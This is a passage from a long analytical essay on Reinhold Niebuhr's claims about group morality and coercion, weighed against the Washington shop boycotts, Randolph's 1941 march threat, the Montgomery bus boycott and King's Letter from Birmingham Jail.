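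Ralph Bunche and Abram Harris, two scholars at Howard University, had predicted that a fight over a few thousand shop jobs would divide Black workers from white ones and provoke white employers and workers to retaliate. Little retaliation followed. In the only case Pacifico knows of, managers at Union Station replaced their Black waiters with white waitresses in 1939 out of sympathy with Peoples Drug. But Bunche and Harris were right that the method could do little about unemployment as a whole.

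The boycotts support Niebuhr's modest forecast of "some measure of success" and, to some extent, his low opinion of persuasion. By 1933, Pacifico writes, the two main civil rights organisations, the NAACP and the Urban League, had got no noticeable results from education, negotiation and interracial cooperation, whereas the Alliance got results within days. But the Alliance chose the places where Black customers had most power, so we can't infer from its successes how a boycott would have fared elsewhere.

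### Randolph's threat to march

In 1941, A. Philip Randolph, who led a union of Black railway porters, planned a march of thousands of people in Washington. American factories were filling with weapons orders, but many would not hire Black workers. Randolph wanted President Roosevelt to end discrimination in the defence industries and the armed forces. Two leaders of the New Negro Alliance helped him, Eugene Davidson as assistant national director of the march and Thurman Dodson as chair of the local committee.

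On 25 June, a week before the march was due, Roosevelt issued Executive Order 8802, and Randolph called off the march. The order banned racial discrimination in industries with defence contracts and set up a Fair Employment Practices Committee to investigate complaints.

Unlike a boycott, the planned march did not threaten to withhold work, money or custom. Roosevelt risked something less definite, since a huge march could have led to disorder in the capital and would have embarrassed a president who was asking Americans to arm in defence of democracy. Like a hunger strike, such a march coerces its target mainly through what other people will think of him. The threat worked before anyone had to march, so we can't know how many would have come.

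Roosevelt did not grant the demand to desegregate the armed forces, which remained segregated until President Truman ordered a change in 1948. The new committee also had little power over employers who ignored it. Black workers entered industry in large numbers, but Pacifico attributes this to the wartime recovery and a labour shortage as well as to Roosevelt's order. After the war, she writes, employers in Washington and elsewhere still kept most Black workers out of all but the lowest-paid jobs.

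Roosevelt issued the order just before the deadline, which fits Niebuhr's claim that white Americans would yield only under pressure. But he also needed factory workers, so he had his own reason to act. The march is therefore better evidence that a threat can determine when a government acts than that it can make a government act against its interests.

### Niebuhr's counsel of patience

Niebuhr said little about such tactics when they might have embarrassed people he was trying to work with. In the 1930s he chaired the trustees of the Delta Cooperative Farm in Mississippi, where poor Black and white farmers worked together. He and his colleagues assured local white ministers that the farm would not unnecessarily challenge Southern prejudices. He defended this as expedient because he thought economic cooperation was worth having even with that concession.

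The episode comes from James Cone's *The Cross and the Lynching Tree*. Cone was a Black theologian who taught at Niebuhr's old seminary in New York, and his chapter on Niebuhr is the most searching criticism of Niebuhr's record on race. Cone also describes a dispute at Niebuhr's former church in Detroit. Two Black people tried to join, many members objected, and both sides asked Niebuhr for help. He told the church council that he did not see how a church could bar people because of their race, but that he did not think "we are ready" for a fully interracial congregation. The new pastor, who had supported admitting the two, lost his job after Niebuhr apparently criticised his methods.

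In 1954 the Supreme Court ruled that segregated public schools were unconstitutional, and it later told the states to desegregate "with all deliberate speed". Niebuhr welcomed the ruling. He thought the phrase was wise because it gave white Southerners time to adjust, though it also gave them room to delay. He advised Black Americans to be patient and trust that history would gradually bring justice. He admitted that this advice would not appeal to people suffering injustice, but he still thought it was wise.

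King asked Niebuhr to sign a petition urging President Eisenhower to protect Black children who were integrating Southern schools. Niebuhr declined. He told his friend Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, that such pressure would do more harm than good, and he thought white ministers from the South would have more effect. A petition is about the mildest form of pressure, and this one asked only that the government protect children. In 1932 Niebuhr had doubted that even a large number of sympathetic white people could bring about equality, but now he was relying on a few Southern ministers to do it.

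### The crisis of 1963 and the war in Vietnam

In September 1963 a bomb killed four girls at a Black church in Birmingham, and Niebuhr discussed the attack on the radio with the novelist James Baldwin. Niebuhr called King one of the great Americans of the day and agreed with Baldwin that the white church had failed. When Baldwin spoke of love, Niebuhr objected that groups do not love one another and said that "love is the motive, but justice is the instrument". Baldwin replied in a similar spirit that he did not care whether segregationist senators liked him, only that they had the power to keep him out of a home or a job.

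Cone writes that Baldwin was furious while Niebuhr stayed calm, and that Niebuhr kept moving the conversation from race to class. Elsewhere, Cone quotes Niebuhr as calling "separate but equal", the 1896 doctrine that had made segregation legal, "a very good doctrine for its day". Niebuhr argued that it had let talented Black people disprove the belief that they were innately inferior. This defence is strange because Niebuhr had rejected privileged people's claims to superior ability in 1932.

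Niebuhr did change in some respects. He admitted that he had been slow to see how little the Civil Rights Act of 1964 would do for unemployed people in Northern cities, and after the riots of 1967 he wrote that the American dream had become a nightmare for Black people. He also wrote the foreword to *King, Bennett, Commager, Heschel Speak on the War in Vietnam* (1967), a pamphlet that included King's speech against the war. According to the King Institute, he said King had "the right and a duty" to speak about it. Many of King's usual supporters thought he should have kept quiet, so Niebuhr was no longer simply siding with the cautious.

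### Whether Cone's criticism touches the argument

Cone charges that Niebuhr had "eyes to see" Black suffering but lacked the "heart to feel" it as his own. White mobs lynched nearly five thousand Black people between 1880 and 1940, but Niebuhr, who often wrote about the crucifixion, said very little about the lynchings. He lived near Harlem for decades, yet Cone finds only one conversation on race between him and a radical Black intellectual, Baldwin. Cone contrasts him with the German theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer, who taught Sunday school at a Black church in Harlem during his single year at the same seminary.

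Some of Cone's criticism is guesswork, as when he supposes that Niebuhr dismissed Malcolm X as crazy. In Niebuhr's defence, he led a committee on racial problems in Detroit, supported the interracial farm in Mississippi and backed King's march from Selma. King praised his "great prophetic vision" when inscribing a book to him in 1958, though inscriptions are seldom critical. Gushee argues that Niebuhr was right about white Americans in 1932, whatever his commentary on race lacked. That doesn't answer Cone, who thought Niebuhr understood the problem well and complained that he did so little about it.

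A better defence of Niebuhr's patience is that by 1954 the courts had ordered the South to desegregate, so Black Americans no longer relied only on white goodwill. Niebuhr had always judged methods by their results, and he could reasonably fear that moving too fast would provoke a backlash and undo the gains made in court. But a court order puts little pressure on people who expect nobody to enforce it, and Niebuhr had refused to sign a petition asking the president to protect the children the order was meant to help.

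Niebuhr's later caution does not make his argument false. Cone himself called rereading *Moral Man and Immoral Society* during the struggles of the 1960s a revelation. It helped convince him that moral appeals would never make white people give up their supremacy, and he wrote *Black Theology and Black Power* (1969) with Niebuhr in mind. Cone also points out that Niebuhr's caution is evidence for his theory, because Niebuhr had written that people find it hard to feel another group's pain as vividly as their own.

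But the criticism does expose a gap in Niebuhr's argument, because he wanted people to judge each method by its likely consequences and did not ask enough about who should judge. A white professor in New York loses nothing if a school in Arkansas stays segregated for another ten years, so he will tend to worry more about a backlash than about the harm of waiting. The children kept out of the school have the opposite bias and may underestimate the danger of a backlash. But they have a better claim to decide when to act, because they bear most of the harm if either side is wrong. King made a similar complaint about the white moderate in "Letter from Birmingham Jail."

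## King's reading of Niebuhr and the Montgomery bus boycott

King studied Niebuhr between 1949 and 1954, before he had led a campaign, and his student papers record which parts of Niebuhr's argument he accepted at the time. In December 1955, at the age of 26, he found himself leading the bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama, which tested both the argument and his objections to it.

### What King accepted

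*Reinhold Niebuhr's Ethical Dualism*, which King wrote in 1952 for a seminar at Boston University, explains why Niebuhr thought one moral rule could not govern both individuals and groups. An individual should aim at agape, the New Testament's word for a love that seeks another's good and asks for nothing back. A group cannot love this way, so the most we can ask of it is justice, and people may have to use "self-assertion, resistance, coercion and perhaps resentment" to get it. Niebuhr thought justice usually depended on a balance of power. King, borrowing another scholar's summary, noted that when one side is far stronger it simply gets its way, whereas equals have to listen to each other.

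King wrote that he found "very little to disagree" with in this analysis. He objected that Niebuhr could not explain how people become better, although some Christians plainly do. His teacher gave him an A minus and wished he had carried the criticism further. Much of this criticism was borrowed. The King Institute's editors show that King copied several sentences almost word for word from a 1945 article by Walter Muelder, dean of the university's School of Theology.

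The essay is therefore weak evidence of what King thought, but he seems to have held the view already. Kenneth Smith, who taught him at Crozer seminary, later recalled him arguing in 1951 that Niebuhr's emphasis on original sin was too weak a basis for a theory of social change. The editors quote Smith in their notes to *War and Pacifism* (1951), a student essay often attributed to King, though a classmate may have written it. That student essay rejects absolute pacifism on grounds much like Niebuhr's and doubts that the Russians would have reacted to Gandhi as the British did.

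King returned to the problem in *The Theology of Reinhold Niebuhr*, a paper he gave to the Dialectical Society in 1953 or 1954. He praised Niebuhr for correcting liberals who expected knowledge and decency to keep improving together, an optimism that "the brutal logic of events" had discredited. But King understood Niebuhr to mean that good can never triumph over evil within history. In this view, God's grace forgives people without making them sinless, and it works only at the "edge" of history. King asked whether this left any hope for man.

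The question matters to a dispute about bus seats because protesters have to decide what they can expect of their opponents. If their opponents cannot improve, protesters can only keep matching their power, but if they can improve, a campaign may win some of them over.

### Pacifism and nonresistance

King set out his main objection to Niebuhr in *Pilgrimage to Nonviolence*, a chapter of *Stride Toward Freedom* (1958), his memoir of the boycott. Niebuhr's criticism of pacifism confused him at first, but he came to think that Niebuhr had mistaken pacifism for nonresistance, a passive and naive trust in the power of love. King answered that true pacifists resist evil as vigorously as anyone who takes up arms, but without hatred. They would rather suffer violence than inflict it, because inflicting it only multiplies bitterness, while suffering it may shame the opponent into a change of heart.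 He saw boycotts the same way, as "merely means to awaken a sense of moral shame in the opponent", with reconciliation as the end.

King and Niebuhr disagreed partly over a word. Niebuhr distinguished refusing to resist from resisting without violence, and in 1932 he had recommended the latter to Black Americans, though King does not mention this recommendation in the chapter. Niebuhr thought that anyone who organises a boycott has already accepted coercion and should admit it. King came close to admitting it when he called his own position a "realistic pacifism" and described it as the lesser evil, not as sinless. He added that pacifists would have more appeal if they stopped claiming to be free from moral dilemmas, which was much the same as what Niebuhr had been telling them for years.

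Niebuhr and King differed over what a boycott does to the person it targets. Niebuhr held that it restrains him whatever he feels, while King hoped it would also reach his conscience. A boycott may do both, but an opponent who is ashamed may give way before his losses force him to.

*Pilgrimage* is not an entirely reliable account of how King's thinking developed. *Becoming King* points out that he stressed white thinkers in it and played down Black influences such as Benjamin Mays, the president of Morehouse College, where King had studied as an undergraduate. He also sought input on the chapter from three other people, including the pacifist Bayard Rustin. As a boy, King had passed places where mobs had lynched people and had watched the Ku Klux Klan at night. He already knew that groups can be wicked, and Niebuhr probably gave him an explanation for it.

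The chapter also makes King sound more Gandhian in 1955 than he was. He wrote that when the protest began, his mind went back "consciously or unconsciously" to the Sermon on the Mount and Gandhi's method. According to Waging Nonviolence (2014), he did not use the term "nonviolence" in his early talks to the boycotters and admitted knowing little about Gandhi's campaigns. After someone bombed his house, armed watchmen guarded it.

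### Twenty-one months of asking

Montgomery's buses reserved the front seats for white passengers, even when no white passengers were on board and Black passengers were standing. If those seats filled, the driver could tell Black passengers sitting further back to give up theirs. Black passengers often had to pay at the front, get off and board again at the back, and sometimes the bus left before they reached the door.

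In March 1954 the Women's Political Council, a group of Black professionals, asked Mayor W. A. Gayle for three changes: no one should have to stand over an empty seat, no one should have to pay at the front and then board at the back, and buses should stop at every corner in Black districts, as they did in white ones. Stanford University's *Montgomery Bus Boycott* recounts that when little came of this, the council's president, Jo Ann Robinson, wrote to the mayor that at least 25 local organisations were talking about a boycott. In March 1955 police arrested a 15-year-old, Claudette Colvin, for refusing to give up her seat. Black leaders then went to both the manager of the bus company and the City Commission, according to American Heritage, but the seating rules did not change.

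On 1 December 1955, police arrested Rosa Parks, a seamstress, for the same offence. Robinson's council asked people to stay off the buses for one day, Monday 5 December. King and his wife thought 60 per cent support would make the day a success. When King drove round the city at the morning peak, he saw no more than eight Black passengers on the buses.

That afternoon the organisers founded the Montgomery Improvement Association and elected King its president, partly because he was too new in town to have made enemies. They almost ended the boycott at that meeting. One speaker argued that they should stop while it was still a success, because the company would give them what they wanted for fear of another boycott, whereas white people would laugh at them if they went on and people drifted back to the buses. The argument had some merit, since Randolph's march had worked as a threat, but Robinson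 had already threatened the mayor with a boycott and got nothing. They left the decision to a mass meeting that evening. UPI (1955) reported that about 4,000 people voted to stay off the buses until "some arrangements have been worked out".

King told the meeting that they had "got to use the tools of coercion" as well as those of persuasion, which is hard to reconcile with the view that boycotts are merely a means to awaken shame. He also called his listeners "the disinherited of this land", though he may not have taken that word from Niebuhr, since Case had used it too. The King Institute quotes him describing Gandhian nonviolence as "a Niebuhrian stratagem of power". He seems to have seen the boycott both as coercion and as a way to awaken shame, and to have stressed whichever view suited his audience.

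### The comparison with the White Citizens' Councils

The day before the boycott began, King read a newspaper article implying that the boycott's organisers were copying the White Citizens' Councils. White segregationists had founded the councils across the South after the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against school segregation. The King Institute's *White Citizens' Councils (WCC)* describes their members as more middle and upper class than the Klan's. The councils used violence and intimidation, but also economic pressure.

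The article troubled King. In *Stride Toward Freedom* (and in his posthumous autobiography, as *Montgomery Movement Begins*), he recalls asking himself whether a boycott was basically unchristian and whether lasting results could excuse an immoral method. He conceded that the Councils often used boycotts to deprive Black people and their white sympathisers of "the basic necessities of life".

King gave himself two answers. The first was that the Councils wanted to keep Black people down, while the boycotters wanted justice and obedience to the law of the land. They meant "to put justice in business", not to put the bus company out of business. The second was that they were withdrawing their co-operation from an evil system, not merely their custom from a company, and the company would suffer because it was part of that system. He connected this with Henry David Thoreau's essay on civil disobedience,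 which he had read at college, and from then on he rarely used the word "boycott", preferring "massive noncooperation".

The second answer is weaker than King thought. The bus company lost the same fares however the boycott was described, and a member of a Citizens' Council could also say that he was refusing to co-operate with a system he considered evil, namely integration. To decide which of them was right, we have to return to King's first answer, that one side sought justice and the other did not. This is Niebuhr's test, which judges coercion first by its end.

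King might have put more emphasis on the difference in what the two groups took away. Someone who loses his job or his credit for supporting integration may be unable to feed his family. Montgomery's boycotters withheld only their own fares, and they bore much of the hardship themselves by walking to work. Bus drivers could still lose their jobs, as the Lancashire spinners had, so the difference is large but still one of degree.

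### How the boycott lasted

The association asked only for courteous drivers, Black drivers on mainly Black routes, and first-come, first-served seating, with Black passengers filling the bus from the back and white passengers from the front. The seating plan would still have divided passengers by race, but nobody would have had to give up a seat.

City and company officials rejected the proposals at a meeting on 8 December. The next day, according to the King Institute's *Montgomery City Lines to limit service; factions fail to compromise*, the company announced that it would cut service to most Black districts. The novelty of the boycott was wearing off by then, but the cuts left people who might have gone back to the buses with fewer to ride. Norman Walton, writing soon after the events in *The Walking City, A History of the Montgomery Boycott*, judged that the cuts did more to consolidate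 the movement than anything before them.

Black taxi companies had agreed to support the protest, but the city began penalising their drivers. The association then set up a car pool on the advice of T. J. Jemison, a minister who had organised one during a shorter boycott in Baton Rouge in 1953. The Montgomery pool grew to about 300 cars. Rufus Lewis, who first ran it, testified that contributions paid for the rides, so passengers travelled free (Walton, 1956, *The Walking City*). Churches supplied station wagons. Many people walked, some as much as twelve miles a day by King's account.

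At the end of January 1956 someone bombed King's house, and a second bomb followed at the home of E. D. Nixon, the former head of the local NAACP. Mayor Gayle joined the Citizens' Council in January. In February a grand jury indicted 89 boycott leaders, by the Montgomery Advertiser's count, under a 1921 law against conspiracies to interfere with lawful business. The Supreme Court's 1938 ruling on pickets had restrained federal judges but did not prevent a state prosecution. A judge convicted King in March and sentenced him to pay $500 or spend 386 days in jail.

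The prosecution was meant to frighten the boycotters, but it brought them national publicity and support from outside the city. Ross had thought nonviolent disobedience wins mainly through the sympathy of onlookers, and in Montgomery the onlookers helped keep the boycott going. They had much less effect on the white officials who had to decide whether to concede.

The demands also grew. On 1 February, after eight weeks of refusals, the lawyers Fred Gray and Charles Langford filed a federal suit to have bus segregation declared unconstitutional. In June, Time magazine reported that the leaders of a two-week-old bus boycott in Tallahassee, Florida, had rejected an offer that included first-come, first-served seating. Montgomery's officials could have settled the boycott there on roughly those terms in December.

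### The company bent before the city did

The National Park Service puts the bus company's loss at between 30,000 and 40,000 fares a day. This figure counts passengers, so we can't infer from it how much profit the company lost or how long it could have held out. But the company couldn't sell its empty seats later, and its buses ran almost empty for most of a year.

In the December talks, company officials had insisted that state and city laws required them to enforce segregation. This was a reason to reject the seating plan, but not to refuse courteous treatment. The following April, after a Supreme Court decision in a case about segregated buses in South Carolina, the company's parent firm, National City Lines, told its Montgomery drivers to stop enforcing the segregation laws. City officials would not accept the order, and segregation continued.

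The company's change fits Niebuhr's account well. Nothing suggests that its managers were ashamed. They had lost most of their passengers, and the decision gave them a legal reason to do what would bring those passengers back. National City Lines faced lost fares and legal risk at the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

The boycott worked much less well on the city than on the bus company, because it withheld money from the company, while elected officials had the power to change the seating rules. A boycott can make an opponent want it to end without making him willing to concede. The Park Service writes that the city became desperate to end the boycott, but this desperation led it to attack the car pool rather than offer better terms.

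### Browder v. Gayle

Gray sued on behalf of women whom drivers had mistreated or police had arrested on the buses, including Aurelia Browder, Claudette Colvin, Susie McDonald and Mary Louise Smith. A fifth plaintiff, Jeanatta Reese, withdrew under pressure. Gray left Parks out because she was already appealing her conviction, and he wanted the judges to decide only one question. According to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Browder v. Gayle (1956)*, the defendants included city officials and the bus company.

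Three federal judges heard the case and ruled two to one on 5 June 1956 that segregation on the buses was unconstitutional, relying on the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against school segregation. They did not order an immediate change, and the city appealed, so the boycott went on.

According to the King Institute's *Browder v. Gayle, 352 U.S. 903*, King was in a local courtroom on 13 November, where the city was trying to shut down the car pool, when a reporter told him that the Supreme Court had upheld the ruling. The association did without the car pool for more than a month rather than return to segregated buses. The Court's order reached Montgomery on 20 December, and the boycott ended that day, after 381 days. King boarded an integrated bus the next morning.

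### What the boycott won

The city never gave in to the boycott. It rejected the mild demands of December 1955, kept the buses segregated after it lost in court in June 1956, and asked the Supreme Court to reconsider after it lost again in November. A court order, backed by federal power, ended the segregation. Case would have called this public coercion. The legal argument did not depend on the boycott, since it rested on the 1954 ruling, and police had arrested Colvin and Smith before the boycott began.

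Stewart Burns gives the protesters more credit. In *Daybreak of Freedom* (1997), he contrasts the slow, measured way federal courts had been undoing segregation with Montgomery, where Black citizens organised for over a year to challenge it. Stanford University similarly concludes that the boycott demonstrated the potential of nonviolent mass protest. Both are right that the boycott was a formidable challenge, but the chronology gives little reason to think it forced the city to concede.

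A better case for the boycott is that it helped to produce the lawsuit. Nobody brought such a suit in the ten months after Colvin's arrest. The plaintiffs had to sue under their own names in a city where people were bombing houses, and one of the five became frightened and withdrew. It was probably easier for the other four to go on while thousands of their neighbours were walking to work for the same cause. The boycott also made the issue impossible to drop, and *Time* wrote in June that the ruling had given it "a sharp legal edge". The boycott seems to have hastened the end of bus segregation, but it probably could not have brought it about without the court.

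The ruling settled the seating dispute but did not require the bus company to hire Black drivers, one of the three original demands. King thought the boycott's real meaning lay in the participants' growing self-respect.

There is less evidence that nonviolence won over the boycotters' opponents. In a second essay called *Pilgrimage to nonviolence* (1960), King admitted that many white people in Montgomery were probably still bitter towards Black leaders. He wrote that the privileged first react with bitterness to any demand, even a peaceful one, and that nonviolence changes those who practise it before it affects anyone else. He still expected it to stir the opponent's conscience eventually. His belief is hard to test because he didn't say how long this should take, and the bitterness of 1960 is as consistent with Niebuhr's view as with his.

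King spent much of 1957 and 1958 building the new Southern Christian Leadership Conference and hoping to repeat the success of Montgomery. He found it easier to inspire audiences than to organise a mass movement, according to the King Institute's *The Papers of Martin Luther King, Jr. Volume IV*. Montgomery had offered unusually good conditions for a boycott. One bus company depended heavily on Black customers, who could find other ways to travel, and anyone at a bus stop could see whether the boycott was holding.

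## What the Letter from Birmingham Jail says about privileged groups

In April 1963, white clergymen criticised King's campaign in Birmingham, Alabama. They thought that judges and local leaders could deal with segregation, which they did not defend, and that marches would only make this harder. King answered from jail with a long letter defending pressure, citing Niebuhr to explain why a city's leaders would not act without it.

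### The clergymen's advice

In January 1963, eleven Alabama clergymen published an appeal to white people who were angry that the courts would soon desegregate some schools and colleges. The clergymen told them to argue their case in court and to obey the judges in the meantime. Grace Presbytery's *The White Ministers' Law and Order Statement* (1963) reprints the appeal with the statement that followed in April.

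On 12 April, Good Friday, eight of the eleven gave similar advice to Black protesters. They called the demonstrations "unwise and untimely" and complained that outsiders were partly leading them. They wrote that people who were consistently denied their rights should press their cause "in the courts and in negotiations among local leaders, and not in the streets". They asked Black residents to withdraw support from the protests and praised the police for staying calm.

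The clergymen applied the same rule to both sides. They did not rely on moral suasion alone, because a court order coerces the losing side. They objected to private citizens applying the pressure themselves. But segregation stayed in force while a case went through the courts, so the delay harmed Black residents far more than white ones.

When the protests began that April, Birmingham's voters had just rejected Eugene "Bull" Connor, the segregationist who ran the police, and elected the milder Albert Boutwell as mayor. According to Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Letter from Birmingham Jail*, many critics asked why King had started protests so soon after the election, and they thought elections were a better route to justice than direct action. Direct action means sit-ins, marches, boycotts and similar pressure outside courts and elections.

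On the day the statement appeared, police arrested King for marching in defiance of a court injunction. He began his reply in the margins of the newspaper that had printed the statement and continued on scraps of paper, as Bhamwiki's *Letter from Birmingham Jail* describes. His colleague Wyatt Walker pieced the text together outside the jail. The movement never sent it to the eight clergymen but used it to answer critics across the country. The letter was therefore itself an attempt to persuade, aimed at the onlookers whose sympathy Ross had thought decisive.

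### Why negotiation needed a crisis

King wrote that a nonviolent campaign has four steps: collecting the facts to find out whether an injustice exists, negotiation, self-purification and direct action. Self-purification meant workshops in which volunteers asked themselves whether they could take a blow without hitting back and endure jail.

King thought it was plain that Birmingham had more unsolved bombings of Black homes and churches than any other city in the country, that its courts treated Black people unjustly, and that its officials had refused to negotiate in good faith. The merchants did negotiate, in September 1962, and promised among other things to take down the racial signs in their stores. In return, local Black leaders agreed to hold no demonstrations. The merchants took down a few signs but soon put them back, and they left the rest up.

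The merchants made their promises when they could still expect demonstrations, and broke those promises after Black leaders called the demonstrations off. They behaved as people would if they wanted to avoid trouble and had not changed their minds. King concluded that another round of talks would end the same way unless the merchants had something to lose.

King therefore planned the protests for Easter, the busiest shopping season after Christmas. He called the resulting loss of trade a "by-product" of direct action, although he had chosen the date to produce it.

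The clergymen had asked for negotiation, and King replied that negotiation was "the very purpose of direct action". He meant to create enough tension that a community which had refused to negotiate would have to face the issue. A merchant can refuse to meet Black leaders for years if he loses nothing by it. A half-empty shop in the week before Easter gives him a reason to meet them, even if he still thinks he has done nothing wrong. For much the same reason, Niebuhr had doubted the value of talks between very unequal parties.

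King used "tension" in two senses in the letter. He compared his protests to Socrates unsettling people's minds to free them from half-truths, which is persuasion. But the tension a merchant feels when he loses Easter sales is coercion, and he can feel it without thinking any differently about race. King didn't distinguish between the two. He probably wanted both, but the clergymen had objected only to the coercion.

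King also wrote that protesters bring existing tension to the surface rather than create it, as a doctor opens a boil. This can be reconciled with his plan to create a crisis if the conflict already existed but only Black residents were harmed by it. A boycott then harms white merchants too, because they lose sales.

### Boutwell and the word "wait"

King had already postponed the campaign twice, first until after the March election and then, when Connor reached the run-off, until the day after the run-off. He wanted Connor to lose and did not want protests to cloud the issue. But when Boutwell won, King gave him no time to act before the protests began. King argued that Boutwell was much gentler than Connor but just as committed to segregation, and that the new administration would need about as much prodding as the old one.

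The clergymen could reasonably have asked King to wait and see, because nobody yet knew how Boutwell would govern. They mentioned signs of "increased forbearance", but they asked for an open-ended delay, naming nothing that Boutwell had promised and no date by which he ought to act. King's own postponements show that he would accept a delay if it had a purpose and an end.

Black Americans had heard the word "Wait!" for years, King wrote, and it had "almost always meant 'Never'". He then described what waiting was like in one very long sentence, which includes lynchings, killings by the police, and a six-year-old girl crying because the amusement park she has seen advertised on television does not admit Black children. These examples are part of his argument, because whether to wait depends on how much harm the delay will do as well as on how likely patience is to work. The clergymen had mentioned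 only the "natural impatience" of people whose hopes were slow to come true.

A white man in Texas had written to King that Black people would get equal rights eventually and that he might be in too great a religious hurry. King replied that time is neutral and that people of ill will had used it better than people of good will. Niebuhr had by then been advising patience for years, so King was using what Niebuhr wrote in 1932 against advice that Niebuhr himself now gave.

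### The white moderate

King wrote that he had "almost" concluded that the white moderate was a greater obstacle to Black freedom than the Citizens' Councils or the Klan. He described the moderate as someone who agrees with the goal but not the methods, and who prefers a "negative peace", in which nobody makes trouble, to a "positive peace", in which people have justice. Niebuhr had also ranked equal justice above peace and argued that the existing peace contained hidden coercion. King does not name Niebuhr in this passage, but it is closer to *Moral Man and Immoral Society* than the sentence in which he does name him.

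King writes that he has almost concluded that the white moderate, not the Klansman, is the great stumbling block to Black freedom. A moderate who writes a disapproving letter does less harm than a Klansman with a bomb, so the claim makes more sense as one about who could change the outcome. Moderates might come to support King, as Klansmen never would, and a city's leaders could hold out much longer while respectable people told them that the protesters were the problem.

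King answered the charge that peaceful protests lead to violence by asking whether we should condemn a robbed man because his money tempted the robber. The analogy shows that the blame lies with those who commit the violence. But unlike the robbed man, King sought a confrontation, since he set out to create a crisis in a city that he himself called brutal. Organisers who expect the police to beat people should take the injuries into account when planning a campaign, even though the police are to blame for them.

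King also objected to the clergymen's praise of the police. In an early version of the letter, he admits that officers had been rather disciplined in public, although he says their dogs had bitten six unarmed people, and he asks what purpose the discipline served. He had always preached that people must not use immoral means to reach moral ends, and he now added that it was at least as wrong to use moral means "to preserve immoral ends". Like Niebuhr, he judged the use of power first by its end. He had reason to worry about disciplined policing. Westbrook recounts that in Albany, Georgia, Laurie Pritchett had deflected an earlier campaign by staying calm, making orderly arrests and having plenty of jail space.

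### "Seldom" and "never"

King mentions Niebuhr in his answer about Boutwell. He first says that the movement has not made "a single gain in civil rights" without determined legal and nonviolent pressure. He then claims, appealing to history, that "privileged groups seldom give up their privileges voluntarily". An individual may see that he is wrong and change his conduct, King says, but he adds, citing Niebuhr, that "groups tend to be more immoral than individuals". The next paragraph opens with the stronger claim that "freedom is never voluntarily given by the oppressor".

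King writes that privileged groups "seldom" give up their privileges voluntarily, not that they never do, and he bases this on history. He makes a stronger claim about oppressors, who he says "never" give freedom voluntarily, and cites "painful experience" for it. Both claims may be true, because a group can voluntarily give up one privilege and still refuse to treat other people as equals.

The letter contains examples of such voluntary concessions. King thanks Earl Stallings, one of the eight clergymen, for welcoming Black worshippers to his church the Sunday before, and the Catholic leaders of Alabama for integrating Spring Hill College several years earlier. He does not say that anyone forced either step. He also lists white Southern writers who had supported the movement, but they acted as individuals, so they are weaker evidence against a claim about groups.

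"Never" is harder to refute than "seldom", partly because it is vaguer. If someone cites a ruler who freed people without being forced to, we can always reply that he was not really an oppressor, or that what he gave was not really freedom. "Seldom" can be checked by counting cases, so it is a better premise for an argument about what to do in Birmingham.

### Which wording came first

Versions of King's *Letter from Birmingham Jail* differ in how they word Niebuhr's point about groups. In one abridged classroom text, groups "are more immoral than individuals". They "tend to be" in both the text that King published in the magazine *Christian Century* on 12 June 1963 and the version in his book *Why We Can't Wait* (1964).

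The American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), a Quaker organisation, first printed the full letter as a pamphlet, which Milestone Documents' *Letter from Birmingham Jail* dates to 28 May. Bhamwiki reports that the Quakers worked from a manuscript copy and that King edited the text for later publications. In the passage on the white moderate, AFSC's *Letter from Birmingham City Jail* and the classroom text both have "the myth of time", while the *Christian Century* has "a mythical concept of time". In the paragraph after the one on Niebuhr, the classroom text also compares the word "wait" to thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects, a comparison the *Christian Century* omits.

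So "are" is probably the earlier wording, and King probably softened it within a few weeks. The classroom text alone isn't proof of this, because it mixes early passages with polished ones. In a note to the final version, King wrote that he had polished the letter but had not changed its substance.

In King's sentence "groups tend to be more immoral than individuals", the words "tend to be" are nearly redundant, because people often say that groups "are" something when they mean that they usually are, as in "men are taller than women". But a strict reader could take "are more immoral" as a law without exceptions, which one decent congregation would disprove. "Tend to be" rules out that reading and is closer to Niebuhr, who had admitted that his title drew the contrast too sharply. It also fits better with "seldom" in the sentence before.

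King kept both "seldom" and "never" from one draft to the other. Even in what seems to be the less careful draft, he did not say that privileged groups always have to be forced to give up their privileges.

### From the premises to pressure

We can set out King's reasoning about Boutwell as follows.

1. Privileged groups seldom give up their privileges voluntarily, because groups tend to behave worse than individuals.
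2. White Birmingham is a privileged group, and its new mayor is a segregationist who wants to keep things as they are.
3. City officials have refused to negotiate in good faith, and the merchants have broken their promises.
4. The new administration is therefore unlikely to act unless someone puts pressure on it.
5. Waiting does serious harm to Black residents, and nonviolent pressure has won gains elsewhere.
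6. So the campaign should begin now.

Niebuhr's claim that groups are more immoral than individuals supports King's argument less than Niebuhr's fame suggests. If individuals gave up an unjust advantage half the time when given good reasons, and groups did so 40 per cent of the time, groups would be more immoral than individuals, but they would not yield "seldom". Niebuhr's comparison explains why groups might be stubborn, but King needed the historical record to show how stubborn they are.

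The record of civil rights gains is harder to interpret than King implied. If a movement applies pressure everywhere, pressure will precede every gain, including any that would have come without it. To learn what argument can do alone, we need cases where people tried only argument. King had only a few, such as the 21 months of requests before the Montgomery boycott and the talks with Birmingham's merchants, and the people who reported them had lost patience with argument.

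Suppose we nevertheless accept "seldom" and take it to mean that, of twenty similar cities where Black leaders rely on talks, two desegregate their shops within a year. Someone who knows nothing else about a twenty-first such city should expect talks to fail there and start preparing a boycott. Evidence about the city can overturn this presumption in favour of pressure. If the mayor has already opened the parks to everyone and the merchants have kept their last agreement, it would be sensible to talk for longer.

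King's four steps for a nonviolent campaign put negotiation before direct action. This order makes sense if his claim that privileged groups seldom give up their privileges voluntarily is a presumption with exceptions. If these groups never yielded to argument, negotiating first would do little except show onlookers that the protesters had tried. Because they sometimes do yield, and talks take little effort, organisers have reason to negotiate even when they expect a refusal. In Birmingham, the merchants had broken promises made in negotiations before King's campaign began, so he had stronger grounds for direct action there than the general claim alone could give him.

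King's claim that privileged groups "seldom" give up their privileges voluntarily also does not show that pressure will work. A group that rarely yields to argument may also rarely yield to a boycott. Montgomery's city government, for example, held out until the Supreme Court ruled against it. King needed separate evidence for the fifth step. His statement that the movement had not made "a single gain" without pressure is not enough, because it does not show how often the movement applied pressure and lost.

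### Just and unjust laws

King had urged white Southerners to obey the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling, yet he was in jail for breaking the law himself. He argued that people have a moral duty to obey just laws and disobey unjust ones, and he gave several ways to tell them apart.

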